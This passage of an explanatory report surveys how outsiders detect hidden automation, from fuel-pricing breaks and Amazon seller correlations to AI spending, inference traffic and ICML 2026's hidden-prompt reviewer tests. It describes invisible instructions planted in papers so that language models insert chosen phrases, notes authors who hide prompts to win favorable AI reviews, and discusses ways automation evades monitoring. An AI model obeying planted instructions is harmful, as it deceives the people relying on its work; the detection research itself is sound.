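Comparing adopters' margins with those of other stations could be misleading. Well-managed stations may be more likely to buy software and to earn more even without it, or a station may buy software because a new rival is already cutting into its margin. The researchers therefore used an *instrument*, a variable that influences whether a station adopts the software but should not affect its margin in any other way.

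Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that the test had flagged by that month. A brand's headquarters can train staff and subsidize equipment, which makes adoption more likely, but it presumably doesn't base national decisions on one station's manager or rivals. In the draft, a 10-percentage-point rise in this share increased a station's chance of adoption by about 6.5 points.

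The result depends heavily on the instrument, since the draft's estimated effect on margins was negligible without it. The instrument would fail if a brand's headquarters told its stations to change prices more often and charge more, without buying any software, because the same order would raise both the number of flagged stations and their margins.

The researchers repeated the analysis using a randomly chosen brand in place of the station's own and found no effect. This makes a nationwide trend an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a policy change within particular brands. More usefully, they also used local broadband quality as a different instrument, since most pricing software needs a good connection, and found similar, somewhat larger effects. A brand's pricing policy should have little to do with the internet speed near each station. A brand-wide order to charge more would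 probably also have raised margins at stations without nearby competitors, but on average those margins did not change significantly.

### Checking the flags without known adopters

The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they could not measure the test's sensitivity or false positive rate. Some of the flags are probably coincidences. If a station's three breaks fell in random weeks, two of them would land within four weeks of each other about 15% of the time, which is close to the 21% of stations flagged. Coincidences would be rarer at stations with fewer than three significant breaks. Adding a fourth measure makes coincidences more likely, since four dates form six pairs rather than three.

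However, coincidental breaks should be spread fairly evenly over the three years, and the flagged breaks are not. If half of the flagged breaks fell in the spring and summer of 2017, instead of the 17% expected from an even spread, then about 40% of the flagged stations belong to a real cluster. The rest may be coincidences or stations that adopted at other times.

Software is a plausible cause of the cluster, but the evidence that it arrived in mid-2017 is weaker than it first appears. In a footnote, Assad and colleagues report that a2i told them it was never active in Germany, contrary to its advertising. Another supplier, Kalibrate, did have German customers, and in mid-2017 it began to distinguish algorithmic pricing from fixed-rule pricing on its website.

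A station might also be flagged as an adopter only because it was reacting to a rival that had adopted. Of roughly 1,270 two-station markets in the draft, 780 had no flagged station, 390 had one and about 100 had two. If the flags of neighboring stations were independent, about 70 markets would have had two. Reactions to rivals, or shared local conditions, could therefore explain some flags but probably not most. Still, the estimated 38% rise in margins comes from those 100 or so markets, so a few dozen mistaken flags could change the estimate a good deal.

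The best check would be to run the same test on stations whose adoption dates are known. The Danish fuel company OK Benzin bought a2i's software in 2011, and some Shell stations in the Netherlands were using it by 2017. If the test found the right dates there, and few breaks at stations known to set prices by hand, we could trust it much more in Germany. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of fuel-pricing software, which would provide a list of stations with known adoption dates.

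Even a correct flag would not show how much of the pricing decision a station had delegated. One supplier claims that 80–90% of station owners do not change its algorithm's default operation, but prices look the same whether or not a manager approves each one. Higher margins also do not show that the software uses AI. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) presents a model in which even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. Older rule-based software could also produce a break.

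### Sellers who follow the market on Amazon

Structural breaks can reveal when a seller adopts software, but they can't identify a seller that has used it from the start. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, instead looked for sellers whose prices followed other sellers' prices. They recorded the prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over several months in 2014 and 2015.

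The method flagged a seller if its price for a product had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the lowest price, the second-lowest price or Amazon's own price. (A correlation is 1 if two series move together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.) The seller also needed at least 20 price changes, because two prices that rarely change can correlate by chance. This flagged 543 sellers, or 2.4% of the total. Requiring only ten price changes would have raised the number to 918.

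Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, used a looser version of this method on Amazon prices collected from April 2024 to April 2025. They inferred that a seller used an algorithm if its price had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the market's average price. They don't mention a minimum number of price changes. On average, this method flagged 31.1% of the sellers in a market.

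Pricing software may well have spread in the decade between the two studies, but the looser criteria could also explain much of the difference. At a correlation of 0.3, movements in the market average account for only 9% of the variation in a seller's price. Chen and colleagues had deliberately ignored sellers who matched the average price, because they doubted this was a useful strategy. Neither study could check its flags against sellers known to use algorithms.

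A person who copies rivals by hand can easily meet these criteria. Suppose all the other sellers of a kettle charge the same price, which changes every midnight, and a shopkeeper copies it at 9 a.m. each day. Her price then matches theirs for 15 hours a day. If each day's price is unrelated to the previous day's, the correlation between her price and theirs is 15 ÷ 24, or about 0.63, which is twice Zhao and Berman's cut-off. If she copied the price at 6 a.m., the correlation would be 0.75, and after three weeks of daily changes she would also meet Chen and colleagues' criteria.

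The method can also flag sellers who don't copy anyone. Two shops that buy from the same wholesaler and add 20% will have perfectly correlated prices, even if neither knows about the other. Conversely, the method would miss a program that set prices according to how much stock was left.

Response times would help distinguish software from people. A seller who matches every change within minutes, day and night, is probably using a program. Chen and colleagues' data could partly show how quickly sellers responded, but Zhao and Berman checked prices only every three hours, so an instant response could look the same as one that took two hours.

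A rough index may be good enough for Zhao and Berman's purpose. They wanted to compare prices in markets with more and less algorithmic pricing, and their findings held at other cut-offs. An investigator who wants to know whether a particular seller uses an algorithm needs much stronger evidence.

### Message traffic on stock exchanges

Some stock exchanges record whether a program placed each order, which gives finance researchers an advantage over those who study petrol stations and online shops. Public trading data leave this out, so researchers who rely on them estimate the activity of high-frequency traders, firms that use very fast programs to trade with their own money, from indirect signs. One such sign is *message traffic*, the number of orders that traders submit, change or cancel.

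*Identifying High Frequency Trading activity without proprietary data* (Chakrabarty, Comerton-Forde and Pascual, 2022) tested message traffic and eight other signs of high-frequency trading on records from India's National Stock Exchange. These records show whether a program sent each order and whether the trader was acting for itself or for a client. High-frequency traders sent an average of 654 messages a minute, traders using programs for clients sent 204, and traders without programs sent 56.

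For each of the nine signs, the researchers compared the total for all traders, which an outsider could calculate, with the true figure for high-frequency traders. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.98, which is encouraging, but part of the correlation for message traffic was inevitable because high-frequency traders sent about 72% of the messages in the total.

Heavy message traffic can also come from programs that play little part in deciding what to trade. A fund manager may decide to buy a million shares and use a program only to split the purchase into small orders. The best sign for isolating high-frequency traders was *strategic runs*, linked sequences in which a trader repeatedly revises an order or cancels and replaces it. But even these runs only measure how much high-frequency trading takes place in a stock. They don't show which firms are responsible, and the Indian records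 did not identify individual firms.

Researchers can also use known cases to improve the measures. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2024) trained machine-learning models on a private dataset that identified high-frequency trading, then used public data to estimate it for American stocks from 2010 to 2023. These estimates outperformed the conventional signs of high-frequency trading. Researchers could do something similar for petrol stations if a few chains disclosed when they adopted pricing software.

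Sometimes speed alone is enough to show that trading is automated. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2020), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, studied races in which several traders try to act on the same opportunity in large British stocks. The most common duration was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, so programs must have sent those orders, although people may have chosen the strategy. The researchers needed the exchange's message records to identify these races, because ordinary order data omit the traders who lost.

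### Why most official decisions are harder to study

Prices suit this kind of inference because they are public and change often, and the time of each change is known precisely. A German petrol station that changes its price six times a day makes over 2,000 pricing decisions a year, and drivers can look up every one. These decisions are easy to compare because a liter of a given fuel is much the same everywhere. Outsiders can also observe many of the things that ought to affect its price, including the wholesale cost and nearby stations' prices, so they can see what a station was reacting to as well as how it reacted.

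A benefits office usually rules on each appeal only once. The ruling may go only to the claimant, often carries a date but no time, and depends on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Two claimants who left their jobs may get different rulings because one had a doctor's note. The referees who decide appeals also have no rival office whose rulings they would be expected to match within the hour.

An investigator could still look for structural breaks in the office's published totals, such as the number of rulings each month and the share that claimants win. But three years of monthly totals provide only 36 values per series, compared with 156 weekly values for one petrol station, and the investigator has one office to study rather than 16,000 stations. If both series broke in the same month, the office probably changed how it handles appeals, though a new director or a change in the law could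 also cause the breaks.

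## Comparing staff, output and spending on AI

An investigator can learn more from a benefits office's published totals by also finding out how many people the office employs. If output per referee rises far above the baseline, something other than the referees is probably doing part of the work. The office has to pay for whatever is doing it, so the investigator can also check the office's spending.

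### Output per employee

The share of the output that the staff can't account for at their old pace is:

unexplained share = 1 − (baseline output per employee ÷ current output per employee)

Suppose 50 referees used to issue 1,000 rulings a month, or 20 each, and 30 referees now issue 1,200, or 40 each. At the old pace, 30 referees would produce only 600 rulings, so half of the current total is unexplained.

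The office would easily pass the capacity test, since a referee who issues 40 rulings a month has four hours for each. Comparing output with a baseline can catch automation that the capacity test misses, but it also raises more false alarms. For example, if half of an office's cases are simple and take 15 minutes, like the simplest ones in Nevada, and the other half take eight hours, the average is just over four hours. If the share of simple cases rises to 80%, the average falls to 1.8 hours, and each referee can issue 2.3 times as many rulings without any new software. Headcounts can also be misleading, because they often leave out outsourced workers.

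The comparison also misses nominal approval if an office keeps its staff. If the 50 referees start signing machine-written rulings and the number of appeals stays the same, each still issues 20 rulings a month.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's internal records to study 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

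By the formula above, 52% of the April output is unexplained. This probably overestimates how much output AI added. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected all their colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, which would account for 32% of the April total. But 52% greatly underestimates how much of the output AI wrote. By the end of the study, developers were using AI for nearly all their work, and the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

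An outsider would have struggled to notice the increase. The code was private, and even if someone had learned that total pull requests grew 3.1 times, part of that growth came from having more active developers. The increase was also gradual, so someone searching for a structural break would have found no obvious date. Output barely changed when the target was announced, but each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more.

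A doubling of output per employee is therefore a reason to investigate an organization, but a change in the kind of work it does could also cause the increase. Many organizations that automate will show smaller increases than the one studied, which placed no limits on its developers' AI budgets. He et al. regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

The internal records also show that the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Customers using the company's software could not have known this.

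Outsiders can measure review directly where the work is public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in public AI research projects. By the end of the period, 17% contained traceable signs of AI use. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such signs. The rate for those with signs was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before any of the study's methods detected AI use, so some of these people were evidently already working with little review.

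### Half a million lines in eleven days

A second software project shows an unmistakable jump in output. Bun is a free program for running JavaScript code. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes translating its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He used Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, which owns Bun and employs him. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes.

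Sumner guesses that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. That is roughly 750 days of work for one engineer, or 68 times as long as he took. Even if his guess is five times too high, he worked about 14 times as fast as one engineer would have. Neither overtime nor an easier mix of tasks could plausibly explain this difference.

The project's public log is good evidence even without the guess. It lists 6,502 commits, including 695 in the busiest hour, or about one every five seconds. The new version added just over a million lines. If Sumner had read around the clock for 11 days, he would have had less than a second for each line. He doesn't claim to have read them all. He read parts of the code, checked the work of the AI reviewers, relied on Bun's large set of automated tests, and then decided to merge the result. An outsider with only the log could have concluded that software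 produced the code and that no one person had read all of it, but would have been wrong to conclude that software also decided to adopt it.

The log alone wouldn't show that the software was AI either, since conventional programs can also translate code between programming languages. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, but outsiders have confirmed part of it. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in a released copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun. So the new version was in use, although the file names don't show who wrote it.

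A benefits office that automated its appeals would probably look more like the software company than like Bun. It can't issue more rulings than there are appeals, so once any backlog is gone, output per referee can rise only if the number of referees falls. If 15% of the referees leave each year and the office replaces none of them, 61% remain after three years. If the number of appeals stays constant, output per referee is then 1.6 times its original level, and that increase is too small and too slow to stand out.

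### The cost of replacing 1,000 caseworkers

Suppose 1,000 caseworkers each decide 20 cases a day, and an agency replaces them with a language model. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. For each case, the model reads 45,000 tokens, roughly a hundred pages, and writes 5,000. At $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the daily cost is:

- Reading: 20,000 cases × 45,000 tokens = 900 million tokens, or $1,800
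- Writing: 20,000 cases × 5,000 tokens = 100 million tokens, or $1,000

The model would cost a total of $2,800 a day, or 14 cents a case. If a caseworker costs the agency $280 a day, including benefits, the wage bill for 1,000 caseworkers is $280,000 a day, or $14 a case, so the model would cost 1% as much.

These prices are on the low side for the most capable models of 2026. Bollinger and colleagues put the cost of writing 5 million tokens at around $75, or $15 per million. Sumner puts the cost of his project at about $165,000, for 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion of repeated input and 690 million of output. Providers charge less for repeated input. If it costs a tenth as much as new input, and output costs five times as much as new input, Sumner's total implies prices of about $10 per million tokens of new input and $50 per million of output.

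Longer reasoning also raises the cost, because many models write out intermediate steps before they answer and providers generally charge for these as output. The table shows how the result changes if the model writes ten times as much. The $3 price for reading in the second row assumes the same five-to-one ratio.

| Price per million tokens (read / written) | Writes 5,000 tokens per case | Writes 50,000 tokens per case |
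|---|---|---|
| $2 / $10 | $2,800 a day (1% of wages) | $11,800 (4%) |
| $3 / $15 | $4,200 (1.5%) | $17,700 (6%) |
| $10 / $50 | $14,000 (5%) | $59,000 (21%) |

In both software projects, AI cost much less than developers would. By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, about 4% of the cost of a developer at $250,000 a year. At the same rate, three engineers would have cost Bun $750,000 for the year, so its $165,000 bill was 22% of the human cost. The bill was this high partly because the copies of Claude had to reread so much.

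The agency's AI bill would be small next to its wage bill unless it used the most expensive model with long reasoning. Investigators should therefore look for a fall in wages as well as a rise in AI spending. In the cheapest case, the agency would spend an extra $700,000 on AI over 250 working days, which could easily go unnoticed in its technology budget, but its wage bill would fall by $70 million. If it kept the caseworkers to sign the decisions, its wage bill would not fall, and investigators would have only the $700,000 to find.

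### Where the spending shows up

Public bodies often have to publish their larger contracts, and freedom-of-information requests can sometimes uncover the rest. Bollinger and colleagues rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as easy to obtain and moderately useful for detecting AI systems that their operators no longer control. They point out that many of these records go back decades, which gives investigators a baseline, and suggest watching for contract changes that gradually widen what a system does. They report no cases of anyone detecting such a system this way.

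The terms of a contract are usually better evidence of automation than its price. Nevada's $2.6 million contract with Google would pay for about 18.6 million rulings at 14 cents each, so the price doesn't indicate how many appeals the system handles. Most of the money presumably goes to building and supporting the system. A contract that charges for each ruling, with an expected volume equal to the office's whole caseload, would be strong evidence that every appeal passes through the software, but it would not show whether the referees review the results.

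Some AI use will never appear in a notice. A model could draft rulings for all 40,000 appeals in Nevada's old backlog for $5,600, at 14 cents each. Many public bodies could spend that much without a public tender. An office may also receive AI as a new feature in case-management software it has used for years, under a contract that may predate the feature.

Company accounts usually combine spending on AI with spending on other software or cloud services, and a private firm may not have to publish accounts at all. Firms that process business payments can see which customers pay AI providers, and some publish totals by industry. But the totals don't identify individual organizations, and a company that rents a model through Amazon or Microsoft may pay for it on the same bill as its data storage.

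Spending is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. At the software company, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Continued use doesn't imply heavy use either. Young cites monitoring data in which 82% of workers who used AI kept using it from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% made it a consistent part of their work.

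Job advertisements can help show what the remaining staff do. Suppose an office stops advertising for referees and starts advertising for "decision reviewers" who must complete 300 reviews in an eight-hour day. That leaves 96 seconds per review, so the advertisement supplies the figures for a capacity test. A fall in advertisements alone is weak evidence of automation, because a hiring freeze would have the same effect.

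### Traffic to inference providers

An organization that rents a model has to send its cases to whoever runs it. One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said the most capable models need at least eight to sixteen specialized chips, and some need more than 70. Few organizations have such equipment, so a small number of cloud companies run most of this inference. Bollinger and colleagues call this the *inference chokepoint* and describe traffic to these companies as the most reliable place to detect hidden AI systems.

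To send a case to a model provider, an office's computer normally has to look up the provider's internet address and then open an encrypted connection. Someone monitoring the line can't read the case, but can see where the connection leads, when it opens and roughly how much data passes through it. If a burst of traffic to a model provider preceded every ruling, the office would almost certainly be using AI to draft or decide its appeals.

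There is little evidence that this is the best detection point. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called it the "single most reliable", but the researchers did not test this claim. Another interviewee, a software engineer, thought looking for technical differences between AI agents and people was futile, since both increasingly use the same devices and connections.

The paper also says that outsiders can monitor the chokepoint without privileged access. This is doubtful for investigating a particular office. The office's network staff, its internet provider and the model provider can all see some of the traffic, and an intelligence agency might be able to intercept it, but a claimant or journalist normally has no access to it. Commercial databases of internet address lookups generally don't record who made each lookup.

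Even people who can see the traffic may not recognize it as AI traffic. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) explain that many AI services share delivery networks with unrelated websites. Cloud companies resell models under addresses that belong to the customer, and other intermediaries forward requests under names unrelated to AI. The researchers' list of addresses that lead to language models has 184 entries, so the chokepoint looks less narrow.

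Another test measured how well software running on a Windows computer could detect AI agents. Such software has much more information than anyone monitoring the connection from outside. Two simple rules based on a program's behavior wrongly flagged every agent's "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that did not use AI. A detector that also identified the service each program connected to flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs. But when a provider used a shared delivery network, the detector could recognize the connection only for one to five minutes after the computer had looked up the address. It detected an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three. The test covered 12 artificial agents on one computer, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

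The amount of data would not reveal the office's automation either. At about four characters per token, the 20,000 cases that the caseworkers used to decide come to around 4 gigabytes of text a day, which one employee might use in a few hours of video calls.

An organization can avoid the chokepoint by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. The software engineer said that models running on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000 reason poorly. But a government agency can afford better hardware, and routine benefits decisions may not require the most capable model.

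Some of these private systems are visible by mistake. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) searched the internet for a year for exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models, and found them at 152,137 internet addresses. The number of organizations is probably much smaller, since servers often changed address. An exposed server at a benefits office would be good evidence that somebody there was using a language model, but this kind of search would miss a properly secured one.

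### Data centers seen from a distance

Large data centers are much harder to hide than the traffic into them. Satellite photographs can show their construction, cooling equipment and connections to the power grid, and infrared images can show the heat they give off. Nearly all the electricity that computer chips use turns into heat, so either the heat or the power supply gives a rough idea of how much equipment is running. Governments have experience with this kind of monitoring because arms control treaties have long relied on satellites to count missile launchers.

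*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses how states could check each other's compliance with rules on very large AI projects, which use thousands of chips for months. It separates finding hidden data centers from checking what known ones are doing. Satellite images can help mainly with finding hidden ones, and even there the paper treats them as a supplement to six more robust kinds of evidence, including security features built into chips, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

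Power data would be more informative if inspectors could collect it inside a data center. Baker and colleagues propose installing sensors there, such as power meters, to estimate how much computing the chips have done. If the estimate is higher than the operator's declared work would require, some of the computing is unaccounted for. This method requires the operator's cooperation, and the researchers say that important technical problems remain unsolved.

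None of these measurements shows which organizations are using a data center to make decisions. A large cloud data center may serve thousands of customers, and a benefits office would be one of the smallest. Suppose a single server with eight chips, drawing 10 kilowatts, could handle all 20,000 of the office's cases a day. In a 100-megawatt data center, it would account for one ten-thousandth of the power. Even in the office's own building, the server would use only about as much electricity as a few electric heaters.

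## Sending test requests

An investigator who sends an organization test requests can control what it has to respond to. An investigator who only watches may see output per referee rise because the cases became easier, but one who writes the applications can make them equally hard. The investigator can also include something that software and people will treat differently, such as an invisible instruction in a letter to use a randomly chosen phrase. Because the phrase is random, the investigator can calculate how likely a person is to use it by accident, without old letters as a baseline.

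### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran a test of this kind on the researchers who review its papers. It let reviewers choose between a ban on language models and a policy that allowed limited help, such as polishing a review. The organizers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, write that they applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was acceptable. The test had four steps:

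1. For each paper, draw two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000.
2. Hide an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that tells a language model to use both phrases in its review.
3. Search each review for the two phrases assigned to that paper.
4. Have a person check every match, in case the reviewer noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

The dictionary contains about 14 billion possible pairs of phrases, so the chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion. The risk of a false accusation is higher, because a human reviewer may use several dictionary phrases by accident, and ICML checked roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban. The organizers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one of them at 0.0001. If each review contained eight dictionary phrases, which form 28 pairs, the probability would be about the same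 (53,000 × 28 ÷ 14.45 billion ≈ 0.0001).

The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and ICML deleted the reviews. ICML requires people to nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper they submit, and 398 of the flagged reviewers were reviewing under this rule. ICML rejected 497 papers belonging to them. The other 108 reviewers had no papers that ICML could reject on this basis.

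### Why the phrases must be random

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Its main advantage over an ordinary AI-text detector is that it doesn't depend on how people write, because the organizers choose the phrase at random, independently of the reviewer. If a human-written review contains 3 of 1,000 candidate phrases, the chance that the assigned phrase is one of them is 3 in 1,000, whatever the reviewer's style.

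Adding up these chances gives a limit for a whole conference:

probability of any false flag ≤ candidate phrases found in all the reviews ÷ number of candidate phrases

If the result is too high, the organizers can set aside the reviews and phrases with the most matches. They must do this before they look at which phrase belongs to which review, so that their choice can't favor or harm anyone.

The researchers hid the instruction in white text at the end of each paper and tried three kinds of phrase on GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then searched for such phrases in 28,028 reviews from ICLR's 2024 meeting, whose papers had contained no such instructions. The last column gives the estimated number of false flags, based on those reviews, if the organizers flagged every match.

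| Phrase | Candidates | AI reviews that included it, by model | Candidates per unmarked review | Expected false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation, such as a surname and year | 109,989 | 95–100% | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Fixed opening words | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0.012 | 0.3 |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 45–95% | 4.7 | 133 |

The technical terms would have led to more than a hundred false accusations, because reviewers often use such terms and there were only 1,000 to choose from. A good test phrase is therefore one that people rarely write, chosen from a long list. Requiring two phrases, as ICML did, reduces the risk much further.

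The models in these experiments are old by 2026 standards. ICML's tests, run shortly before its submission deadline, are a better guide to current models. In those tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time.

### Why 795 is a minimum

If models followed the instruction 80% of the time, 795 flagged reviews would mean that reviewers had copied about 1,000 from a chatbot. Many more reviewers probably used AI in some other way. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed ICML's reviewers anonymously after the conference had made its decisions. Of 732 respondents who said they were under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model anyway. The survey excluded people the test had already caught.

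ICML placed about 11,000 reviewers under the ban. If 22.5% of them used AI, that would be about 2,500 people, five times as many as the test flagged. The estimate is rough because only a small fraction of reviewers answered the survey, and award-winning reviewers were overrepresented. Adjusting for the awards barely changed the result.

The hidden phrases would have missed most of the AI use in the survey. Of the reviewers who used a language model, 74% used it to edit their own writing and 67% to understand the paper. The phrases will not appear in a review if the reviewer asks a chatbot to explain a theorem and then writes the review alone, or pastes in a draft for polishing without uploading the paper. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes ICML's scheme as aimed at the most egregious copying.

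Among the reviewers whom ICML allowed to use AI, 91.5% said in the survey that they had used it. The test flagged only 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews written under that policy, so the share of flagged reviews greatly underestimates the share of reviewers who used AI.

Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram. It classified 48% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, and 35% among those assigned to the permissive policy. Some of the other 52% of reviews under the ban may have followed the rules, since the ban allowed ordinary grammar checkers and detectors often mistake polished text for AI text. But because the assignment was random, the difference between the two groups is good evidence that the ban reduced AI use without ending it.

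Another reason a missing phrase is weak evidence of human work is that the hidden instruction may never reach the model. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), which applies the same idea to homework, points out that a student who retypes the question doesn't pass on the hidden instruction. A benefits office that scans paper letters would also lose any invisible text.

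### What a flagged review shows about judgment

A language model almost certainly wrote part of a flagged review, but it may not have judged the paper. The reviewer may have given a chatbot the PDF and a few critical notes to expand. Agarwal and colleagues say only that the reviewer used a language model at some point.

Of the 506 flagged reviewers, 51 had used AI in more than half of their reviews. *AI's Latest Casualty*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argues that these people had probably let AI do the thinking as well as the writing. Repeated use makes this more likely, since someone who pastes in one review after another may not be reading the papers closely. But these reviewers could also have reached their own conclusions and routinely used a chatbot to write them up.

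Decisions provide little help in detecting automation. In an experiment, ICML took papers whose authors allowed some AI use in reviewing and randomly moved 1,686 of them to a policy that banned it. These papers had an average score of 3.31 out of 6 and an acceptance rate of 27.0%, compared with 3.32 and 26.5% for those left under the permissive policy. Reviewers may have kept making their own judgments, or the models may have tended to agree with them. At least some reviewers let AI influence their judgment, since 14.8% of those surveyed under the permissive policy said they had used it to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which the policy prohibited.

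### Objections to the hidden prompts

Another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, used hidden instructions in 2026 to enforce a rule in its *Main Track Handbook* against sharing submissions with unapproved language models. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected that a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and led ICML's effort, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of copied AI reviews.

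Both may be right about the people they heard from. The objection is weaker at ICML, where the reviewers under the ban had agreed to it beforehand. But ICML's published policy warned them about penalties without mentioning hidden instructions, so they had not agreed to be tested that way.

A more practical problem is that reviewers may blame a paper's authors for the hidden instruction. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. He initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, and withdrew the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper. His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do hide instructions to try to get favorable AI reviews. NeurIPS says it has told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalize the papers, but a reviewer who doesn't ask about a prompt might still do so.

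Sara Atito, another reviewer, found the same prompt in all four papers assigned to her. If NeurIPS used the same phrases in every paper, it lost the protection that random choice provides. The example phrases in The Transmitter, such as "The claims of the paper", are ordinary enough that a person might write them. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details because it said doing so would make the method less effective.

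Atito's broader objection is that catching a few reviewers does not fix peer review. This is true, and it is a reason not to rely on the test as a reform, but the test can still be used to find out who broke a rule.

### Adapting the audit study

ICML controlled the documents its reviewers received, but an outsider usually has to apply or write in like anyone else. Researchers do this in an *audit study*, where they send matched applications that differ in one feature and compare the responses. In the best-known example, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

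Audit studies of employers have mostly tested for discrimination. The same design could test for automation in at least three ways. The numbers of requests below are based on invented rates, which an investigator would first have to check in a small trial.

The simplest test is to send the same question at different hours. If an office answers as quickly at 2 a.m. as at 2 p.m., and the answers address the specific question rather than just acknowledge it, software is probably writing them. This test needs very few requests. Suppose that a human-run office would give a relevant answer within five minutes to at most one in 20 night-time questions. It would then give three such answers to three questions, sent on different nights, at most once in 8,000 tries. This calculation depends on the one-in-20 figure, which would be far too low for an office with a night shift. If every answer arrives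 after 9 a.m., the investigator learns little, since software can hold its replies until morning.

A second test is to send the same borderline case several times, changing only names and other irrelevant details, and compare the outcomes. Fixed rules will give the same result every time, but human reviewers will sometimes disagree. If 70% of reviewers would allow a particular claim, the chance that ten reviewers deciding independently all reach the same result is about 3% (0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰). Ten matching decisions would be fairly strong evidence against ten independent human judgments. They would not rule out a single reviewer who handled all ten cases, or a supervisor who told the staff how to decide such claims.

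Disagreement is weaker evidence of human judgment, because a language model can also give different answers to the same question. Matching wording in the letters is weak evidence of automation, since an office may have a standard letter for each outcome. The investigator should compare the decisions and the reasons for them.

The third test includes a detail that only a careful reader would notice. For example, an application might give 3 March as the date a job ended, while a letter on page six of the attachments gives 3 May. Only half of the test applications contain this conflict. If the office asks about the date equally often for both halves, probably nobody is reading the attachments carefully.

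Missing the date conflict would not show whether software or a careless referee handled the case. Asking about the date would not show that a person was involved either, because a language model can compare every page and may catch the conflict more reliably than a person. But unlike hidden phrases, the test provides evidence of whether anyone, or anything, examined the case. If an office promises a careful human review and repeatedly misses the conflict, it is probably not keeping that promise, whether or not it uses software.

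### How many applications the detail test needs

The number of applications needed in each half is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of ordinary applications that prompt a question about the date, and p₂ is the share of applications with the conflict that would do so if the office read them carefully. The values 1.96 and 1.645 respectively limit the chance of finding a difference where there is none and the chance of missing a real one to 5% each.

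Suppose an office asks about the date in 5% of ordinary applications, and careful readers would raise it in 20% of those with the conflict. Then:

n = 13.0 × (0.0475 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 120

The investigator needs 240 applications in total. If the test then finds no significant difference, the likelihood ratio is 19 in favor of careless reading, because the chance of this result is 95% if nobody reads the attachments and 5% if people read them carefully.

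A more obvious conflict can save a lot of work. If careful readers would raise it half the time, the investigator needs only about 20 applications in each half. But if the conflict is too obvious, even a cursory reviewer will catch it.

The formula treats every application as independent. If three referees handle all 240, the results partly reflect their individual habits, and the formula overstates the strength of the test.

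### Consent, burden and legal limits

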